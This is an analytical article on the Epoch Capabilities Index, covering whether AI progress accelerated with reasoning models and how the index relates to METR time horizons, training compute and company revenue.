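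WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests it differs because recent training has not targeted its setting, in which systems get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a bend would be hard to detect. Epoch AI adds that the three measures with a speed-up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

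### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI updated the two-line comparison with data from 1 September 2026. Scores rise by 14 points a year among the 13 record-setting reasoning systems, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and by 6 points a year among the ten record-setters among the non-reasoning systems, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The two groups overlap in time because developers were still releasing non-reasoning systems until February 2025.

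The fitted lines also explain why the earlier result put the bend five months before the first reasoning system. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. A bent line has to be continuous, so it can only approximate a jump by starting to climb earlier. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024, when no reasoning system was available, so the date of a bend need not match the date of any actual event.

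Reasoning does not explain all of the acceleration, though. Among non-reasoning systems, the frontier rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3 points a year), then by 7.6 points in the next eight months, to GPT-4.5 (11 points a year). Developers may have improved non-reasoning systems faster from mid-2024, perhaps with some of the training methods used for reasoning systems. Or the scale may be compressed between about 126 and 130, which would make progress through that range look slower than it was.

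### One change of slope or a continuing acceleration

"AI progress has accelerated" can mean that the pace rose once and then stayed constant, or that it is still rising. These two claims have very different implications, but they can look almost the same in the data for years. The next table compares two frontiers. One rises by 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 points a year afterwards. The other rises by 8 points in 2023, and its yearly gain then grows by 3.5 points each year.

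| End of year | Total gain since the start of 2023, one change of slope | Total gain, continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 8 |
| 2024 | 21.3 | 19.5 |
| 2025 | 36.3 | 34.5 |
| 2026 | 51.3 | 53 |
| 2027 | 66.3 | 75 |

For the first four years the two paths stay within 2 points of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical frontier score. They separate clearly only in 2027, when the score would rise 15 points at a constant pace and 22 if the acceleration continued.

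The record-setters up to June 2026 fit a single change in pace better than a steady acceleration. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the frontier gained 13.4 points in 11 months, or 14.8 a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, it gained 12.5 points in ten months, or 14.9 a year. If the pace had been rising by 3.5 points every year, the second rate should have been about 3 points higher than the first. But an error of a few points in the score of o1-mini or Claude Fable 5 could hide a difference of that size.

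The latest data point is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line for reasoning systems gives 167.9 for the release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The new score is about 6 points above the trend and at the upper edge of the interval. At 14 points a year, the trend would not have reached 174 until about April 2027.

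From Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the frontier gained 11.5 points in five months, or about 27 a year, nearly double the earlier pace. A method with many false alarms would flag a pattern like this. Even under a steady trend, one new record in twenty should land above the interval's upper limit. The comparison also mixes two methods, since Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian scoring between the September trend and the new score. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the switch changed scores by about 1 point on average for systems stronger than GPT-4, which is enough to determine whether the new score of 174 lies just inside or just outside the interval. They mention that AI may now be speeding up AI research, but call the score "just one data point".

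### Tests written to defeat current systems

Some benchmark writers discard every question that the best systems at the time can answer, which can create an apparent gain where there is none. Suppose system S would get half of 1,000 candidate questions right. The writer keeps only the 500 that S got wrong, so S scores 0% on the new benchmark. Another system, T, has the same overall ability but different weak spots, and gets half of the 500 right. An index that includes this benchmark will rank T far above S.

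If S failed partly through bad luck, a second run on the same 500 questions would remove some of the bias, but not the part caused by S's lasting blind spots. The selection puts systems that were available when the writer chose the questions at a disadvantage to those released afterwards. Each new benchmark of this type therefore exaggerates the step from one generation of systems to the next.

This practice could create a false speed-up only if it became more common or more severe around 2024. Adversarial NLI, a 2019 benchmark on the list that Ho and colleagues used, was already written to fool the best language systems of the time. More recent additions continue the practice, such as SimpleBench, which is promoted as a test on which ordinary people outscore frontier systems. Nobody knows whether the effect has grown, and the benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell.

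Overestimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is a related problem that is easier to check. If this inflated the scores of the newest systems, those scores should fall as later systems fill in the upper part of each curve. Between the edition that ended in December 2025 and the one from September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and Gemini 3 Flash from 152.9 to 151.7, but GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3. The average change was −0.2 points across the six systems released from October 2025 onward that scored close to 150 or higher in the earlier edition. There is no sign of a systematic correction, at least for systems this close to the upper anchor.

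### The rescaling that removes the bend

The ECI's spacing depends on the logistic formula, so changing the spacing and the formula together can remove the bend, at an ECI of about 129, without changing any predicted score. If distances below 129 stay the same and those above it are multiplied by 8.3/15.5, or 0.54, the frontier rises by 8.3 points a year throughout.

Compressing the scale changes the response curves. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have difficulties well above the bend, so to predict the same scores on the compressed scale, WeirdML needs a slope of 0.15 instead of 0.08, and ARC-AGI needs 0.39 instead of 0.21. The curve of every benchmark whose useful range is above the bend becomes 1.85 times as steep, while easier benchmarks keep their old slopes. A benchmark with scores on both sides of the bend would need a curve with a kink at 129.

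Since both of the ECI's anchors lie above the bend, restoring them to 130 and 150 would undo the compression at the top and stretch the bottom instead. GPT-5 would stay at 150, GPT-4 would drop from 125.8 to 122.7, and GPT-3.5 from 118.6 to about 109. On this rescaled version, AI progress was always as fast as it is now, and the ECI understates early progress.

How quickly benchmarks saturate cannot be used to choose between the two scales. Epoch AI treats a steep curve as a sign that a benchmark will saturate quickly. The compressed scale makes the curve steeper, but it also slows the frontier by the same factor, so the saturation time does not change. Going from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI takes about 13 points on the ECI, or ten months at 15.5 points a year. On the compressed scale it takes 7 points, which is also ten months at 8.3 points a year.

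The slopes are more informative if we assume that old and new benchmarks should be about equally steep. *General capability* found that recent benchmarks were 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and rescaling to remove the bend would raise that ratio to roughly 2.8. Lord's remedy would instead stretch the top of the scale by a factor of 1.5 to make the slopes equal, which would increase the speed-up from 1.85 to about 2.8 times. Anyone who removes the bend therefore has to explain why recent benchmarks separate systems almost three times as sharply as older ones. A narrower range of difficulty within each recent benchmark could be one reason, but the effect would have to be large.

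Researchers could also use the kink to test whether the speed-up is real. They could take the benchmarks with many scores on both sides of 129, let each curve have a different slope on either side, and check whether this improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. If the curves were smooth on the ECI, the compressed scale would imply that all these benchmarks happened to change their behaviour at the same capability. If many of the curves were only about half as steep above 129 as below it, the compressed scale would describe them better, and the case for a real speed-up would be weaker.

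WeirdML gives the sceptic some support because it is a single test that covers systems from both periods and shows no bend in the trend. The mathematics index is evidence against the sceptic, although it also relies on logistic curves. Growth in METR's time horizon, which has its own unit, sped up at around the same time.

### The trend in the arguments of 2026

The most direct use of the trend is forecasting. Ho and colleagues extended their straight line of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and got a capability of 4.4, or about 192 on the ECI. Epoch AI's September line for reasoning systems, extended to the same month, gives about 195. The forecasts are close because the first line averages the slow and fast periods, while the second starts from a later, higher point.

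They also tested this kind of forecast on past data. A line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's frontier, because reasoning systems arrived days later. They chose this date as the worst case for the method. A straight line only extends the past trend, so its prediction interval covers the kind of scatter already in the past data but not a change in how developers build systems.

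Dividing by the trend's slope also converts gaps between developers into time. In the 2025 data, the ten best systems, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another. At 0.55 units a year, that gap equals a little over four months of progress, or three and a half months at the faster pace after the bend.

In November 2026, the main dispute was over whether AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards, had not crossed its threshold for this kind of acceleration. The blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing a report from a few days earlier in which METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate applied to a different internal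 model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability.

A speed-up in research need not produce an equal speed-up on the ECI, because capability also depends on computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with computing power held fixed, better training methods add about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5) of the 0.55 units gained each year. If AI made only this part 1.9 times as fast, the total would rise to 0.82 units a year, or 1.5 times the old pace. Today's trend of about 14 ECI points a year would then become about 21. This assumes that every developer benefits equally and that faster research turns into better methods without diminishing returns, so it is closer to an upper limit.

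Even with a change of this size, it would take about ten months for a typical new record to fall outside the prediction interval, because the frontier would rise above the old trend by 7 points a year and the interval currently extends about 6 points above that trend. One score of 174 is therefore compatible both with steady progress and with an acceleration that has already begun.

Others question whether the score matches what the systems can do at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two systems at the top of the ECI and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. This is consistent with the trend, since a frontier can rise quickly and still be below a given standard, but it shows that a rate in ECI points helps little in predicting when systems will reach that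 standard.

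## Checking the trend against measures outside the index

A growth rate in ECI points means little to someone who doesn't know what a point represents. An outside measure can make the rate meaningful if it has a familiar unit and rises in step with the index. For example, if every ten points went with a fivefold increase in the hours of human work a system can do, a reader could translate growth in points into growth in hours. Researchers have tried hours of work, training compute and company revenue as outside measures.

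A shared upward trend in the index and an outside measure is weak evidence on its own, because any two measures that grow over time will correlate, as pairs of benchmarks do. Departures from the trend are more informative. A system that is unusually strong for its date on one measure should be unusually strong on the other, and a change of pace should appear in both. Even then, the two measures can agree because they share an error.

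### From ECI points to hours

Ho and colleagues matched their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, the length of task in skilled human time that a system completes half the time. They took the systems that had both numbers and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of them. They used the other 40% to check the line. With the horizon h in minutes, the result was

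$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

The combined index predicts time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does. Its R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough systems that also had measured horizons. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten systems had both measures. The index had roughly twice as many, which is still a small sample.

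An R² of 0.85 still leaves sizeable errors. If the horizons are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between two minutes and three hours, a typical prediction is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. The formula predicts a horizon of three hours for GPT-5, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports about 2 hours 17 minutes.

One 2025 unit is about 24 ECI points, so the formula can be rewritten in points:

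| ECI | Predicted 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 130 | 8 minutes |
| 140 | 38 minutes |
| 150 | 3 hours |
| 160 | 14 hours |
| 170 | 67 hours |

Every ten points multiply the horizon by 4.7, and about 4.5 points double it. The yearly growth follows from the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. The constant 4.58 cancels when we compare two years, which leaves

$$\frac{h_{\text{next year}}}{h_{\text{this year}}} = e^{3.69 \times 0.55} \approx 7.6, \qquad \text{doubling time} = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 7.6} \approx 4 \text{ months}$$

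Ho and colleagues give this derivation in a footnote. It yields a doubling time of four months, but they report around five months in the main text. Five months corresponds to 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their 95% interval, and the top of the interval corresponds to 3.4 months.

Because the fit uses the logarithm of the time horizon, linear growth in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The steady ECI chart and the sharply rising METR chart therefore show nearly the same trend on different vertical axes. The fit can't show which axis measures capability better. On the scale described earlier, where capability doubles every 14 ECI points, the horizon is roughly the cube of capability, which is an equally simple relationship.

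The formula also predicts a horizon of about 57 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 169. That is some twenty times longer than the horizon of any system available when Ho and colleagues made the fit. METR published new measurements in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with the 3.8 months the formula implies if ECI rises 14 points a year. Both METR figures are second-hand and "a working week" is imprecise, but the relation seems to have held well beyond its original data.

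Longer extrapolations are much less secure. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues forecast a capability of 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula converts a capability of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours, so the definition of a week changes the result about fourfold. The published 17 weeks matches neither result, although rounding may account for part of the difference from 11.

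### How firm the hours are

Uncertainty in the time horizons carries over to any interpretation of the ECI in hours. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Under the 2025 formula, that interval spans almost 16 ECI points, or more than a year of progress. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise, because all systems face the same tasks. Even so, horizons are much better for confirming a trend over several years than a change of pace within a single year.

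METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined how much the analysis itself affects the results. Part of the effect came from a mistake in METR's program, which until March 2026 included a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less.

Another cause is the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Real systems occasionally fail such tasks, and the fit can only account for these failures by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over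 two hours.

METR then tried other reasonable analyses of the same system. The last column converts each fall into ECI points with the 2025 formula.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Equivalent fall in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | – |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h | 1.9 |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.9 |
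| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | 3.3 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the lengths | 5 h 20 min | 5.2 |

The private-task result depends mostly on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on nearly every attempt at four of the five tasks, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The likelier explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, and that a handful of tasks can change a time-horizon estimate by hours.

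The errors in task lengths matter more when judging whether growth has sped up, because they affect the newest systems most. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which exaggerates the horizons of systems strong enough to solve them. METR found no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. Suppose horizons appear to grow eightfold in a year, doubling every four months. If removing the errors lowers the final horizon by 36%, as it did for Opus 4.6, the true growth is about fivefold and the doubling time is about five months.

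Most of the longest tasks also have only estimated human completion times. METR researcher Tom Cunningham points out that a systematic error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the range from one to four hours, where the frontier was in 2025, contained only 14 tasks.

Of the alternative curves METR tried, one with a single slope shared by all systems best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. With a shared slope, doubling the horizon multiplies a system's odds of success by the same factor on every task. Equal steps on the logarithm of time then have the same justification as equal steps in the Rasch model. The ECI lacks this justification because its slopes differ. For the horizon, the justification covers only METR's tasks, and several other curves predicted almost as well.

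The suite's tasks also became too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. No task in the version used until autumn 2026 takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warns that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By the 2025 formula, 16 hours corresponds to an ECI of about 161. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's updated evaluations, which add much longer tasks. The paper's full title includes the statement that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

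### Hours on tests and hours at work

Even an accurate horizon applies only to one kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a system could do it. METR has no explanation for this result. A system with an ECI of 150 may therefore have a horizon of three hours on well-specified programming and a few minutes on another kind of work.

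In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the time horizons predicted from the ECI with records of work inside AI companies. Practitioners usually assume that five ECI points double the horizon at 80% success, close to the 4.5 points that the 2025 formula gives at 50%. Naam calculates that systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The predicted horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

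Part of this gap arises because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code, while companies presumably base task times on their own experts. The rest may come from vague instructions and goals that nobody can check automatically. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the 16 minutes is partly his estimate.

If the gap were constant, with real horizons always 33 times shorter, they would double just as often but reach the predicted lengths about five doublings late. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts imply. This claim is more serious because it would mean that equal ECI gains bring smaller and smaller gains at work. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports.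 Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as they came to trust the system more, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved.

### Training compute

Training compute is a more physical yardstick than working time because it is a count of arithmetic operations, which can be measured without a benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the training methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier systems. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln F lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means about one-sixth of the training compute.

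The sixfold yearly saving depends heavily on k, because k divides the exponent. Ho and colleagues estimated it separately from three generations of Meta's Llama systems, with four systems in each:

| Systems used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
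| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

A lower k raises the estimated contribution of better methods, measured in compute, in two ways. It attributes less of the frontier's progress to extra compute, which leaves more for better methods, and it makes each unit of progress from better methods equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues do not know why k is lower for LLaMA 3.1 and are more suspicious of that estimate, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it.

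The range of estimates, from no saving to a 50-fold saving, is a reason not to rely on the spacing of the scale. The Llama systems determine k, but the frontier systems determine how fast b rises, and the two groups occupy partly different stretches of the scale. Stretching or compressing one part of the scale can therefore change the estimated saving without changing any benchmark score. Of the frontier's 0.55 units a year, about 0.30 came from better methods and 0.25 from more compute. If the upper part of the scale were stretched by 1.5, as equalising the slopes of old and new benchmarks would require, and the Llama systems stayed where they are, the frontier would gain 0.83 units a year. That would leave 0.57 for better methods, and the yearly saving would rise from 6-fold to about 30-fold. If the upper part were instead compressed by a fifth, the saving would fall to 3-fold.

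Ho and colleagues describe their results as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The range is so wide that only an extreme earlier estimate would have been inconsistent. Training compute therefore gives only a rough conversion for the ECI, about nine points for ten times the compute, and can't confirm that a point means the same at the top of the scale as further down.

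### Revenue and other evidence from companies

Customers pay for systems without knowing their ECI, so revenue looks like an independent check. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fitted the annualised revenue of the leading AI company as an exponential function of the ECI. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, this implies that revenue grows 8.6-fold a year.

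The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, and it puts the ECI's current growth at 15 points a year. Together, these rates give 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in revenue, close to the 14.9 points per tenfold increase in the time horizon in the 2025 formula. The match does not have to mean that customers pay in proportion to the hours of work a system can do, because anything else that grew tenfold a year would also show 15 points per tenfold increase.

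The AI Futures Project does not treat its curve as a law, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. Even with those held fixed, the relation between revenue and the ECI may not be exponential. The group expects revenue growth to slow soon and assumes that revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year. If the ECI kept rising by 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue would then take about 18 to 21 points instead of 15.

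If revenue rises exponentially with the index score, it could be used to test whether the frontier sped up in 2024. Revenue should have grown 3.4-fold a year when the frontier was rising by 8 points a year, and tenfold when it was rising by 15. Anthropic's revenue grew by a steady tenfold a year, with no sign of a speed-up. But a new company's revenue can grow tenfold from almost nothing whatever happens to the frontier, so the test needs revenue for the whole industry.

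The group uses revenue as one of three ways to forecast when AI will replace human programmers at a leading company. The others extrapolate METR's horizons and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which the group takes as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts are robust. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because all three use the same model of growth in computing power and research, and the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement. They tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but admit that they may still have been biased.

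That model also assumes the relation that the compute check was meant to test. It defines the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in methods, so each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points.

METR attempted a more direct check in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to training records, unreleased results and staff. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

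Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's caveats. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the gain. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio to that period's rate. METR considered the staff polls, in which employees claimed to work up to 12 times faster, very weak evidence. Overall, METR estimated that the pace was about twice the earlier one, and possibly between 1.3 and 3 times.

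Outsiders can't judge how strongly the evidence beyond the index supports the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations anyway. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, which leaves open how much of it came from AI.

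### Could both curves share one fault?

Growth in METR's horizons sped up in 2024, at about the same time as growth in the ECI. Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time of METR's horizons fell from seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75 times, close to the 1.95 they found on their own scale. This comparison doesn't depend on the conversion formula, so it looks like independent confirmation. A sceptic could argue that both accelerations came from changes in the tests, which both measures made at about the same level of capability.

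METR's suite combines three sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes SWAA as small computer tasks, HCAST as harder software tasks, and RE-Bench as machine-learning research tasks. The horizons of weak systems depend mainly on the short SWAA tasks, and those of stronger systems on HCAST. SWAA and HCAST may separate systems differently, because a system completes a long task only if every step succeeds.

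Suppose a system's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%. On a one-step task, its log-odds rise by 0.75. On a 20-step task, its success rate rises from 12% to 36% and its log-odds by 1.4, almost twice as much. METR's formula has a slope for each system but none for each task, so it can't represent this difference. A steadily improving system would therefore seem to improve faster once it moved from short tasks to long ones.

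The ECI made a similar transition around 2024, from collections of short questions to steeper benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark, but this corrects for the change in steepness only where enough systems took both the old and new kinds of benchmark, and it can't correct for a change in the skills tested.

The other measures that Epoch AI examined fit this account. Progress sped up on its mathematics index, which joins an older set of competition problems to newer and harder ones, but not on WeirdML, which is a single test throughout. However, WeirdML's record before reasoning systems is short and could hide a real acceleration, so this one exception is weak evidence.

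The analysts overlap as well. The statistician who wrote METR's study of modelling assumptions also worked on Epoch AI's report on acceleration, and announced in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that they were moving to Epoch AI to manage the ECI. One person's habits of analysis could now affect both measures, though this is no reason to suspect either and may improve both.

The sceptic's argument shows only that the agreement could be an artefact. The sizes are plausible, but the 20-step example uses invented numbers, and nobody has published the equivalent for METR's real tasks. The argument also explains a change of pace only at the point where the tests changed. METR's new suite creates another such point, so a jump in horizons at the end of 2026 could also be an artefact of the change in tests.

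METR could test the argument directly by giving each task its own slope and checking whether the bend remains. It lists this as a reasonable change that it had no room to try. A simpler check would use only HCAST to measure every system from GPT-4 onwards, so that the tests don't change during the period. For the ECI, someone could run systems from 2023 on benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, which is still possible for systems with downloadable parameters. If the speed-up appeared on each set of tests separately, a change of tests couldn't have caused it.

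Evidence from outside automatically scored tests would be better still, but most of it starts too late. OpenAI's monthly success rates on its researchers' own tasks begin in January 2026, so they can't show what happened in 2024. METR's update includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only current systems. If METR gave the same tasks to systems from 2023 and 2024, the scores would show whether progress on hard-to-check work changed pace when the ECI did.
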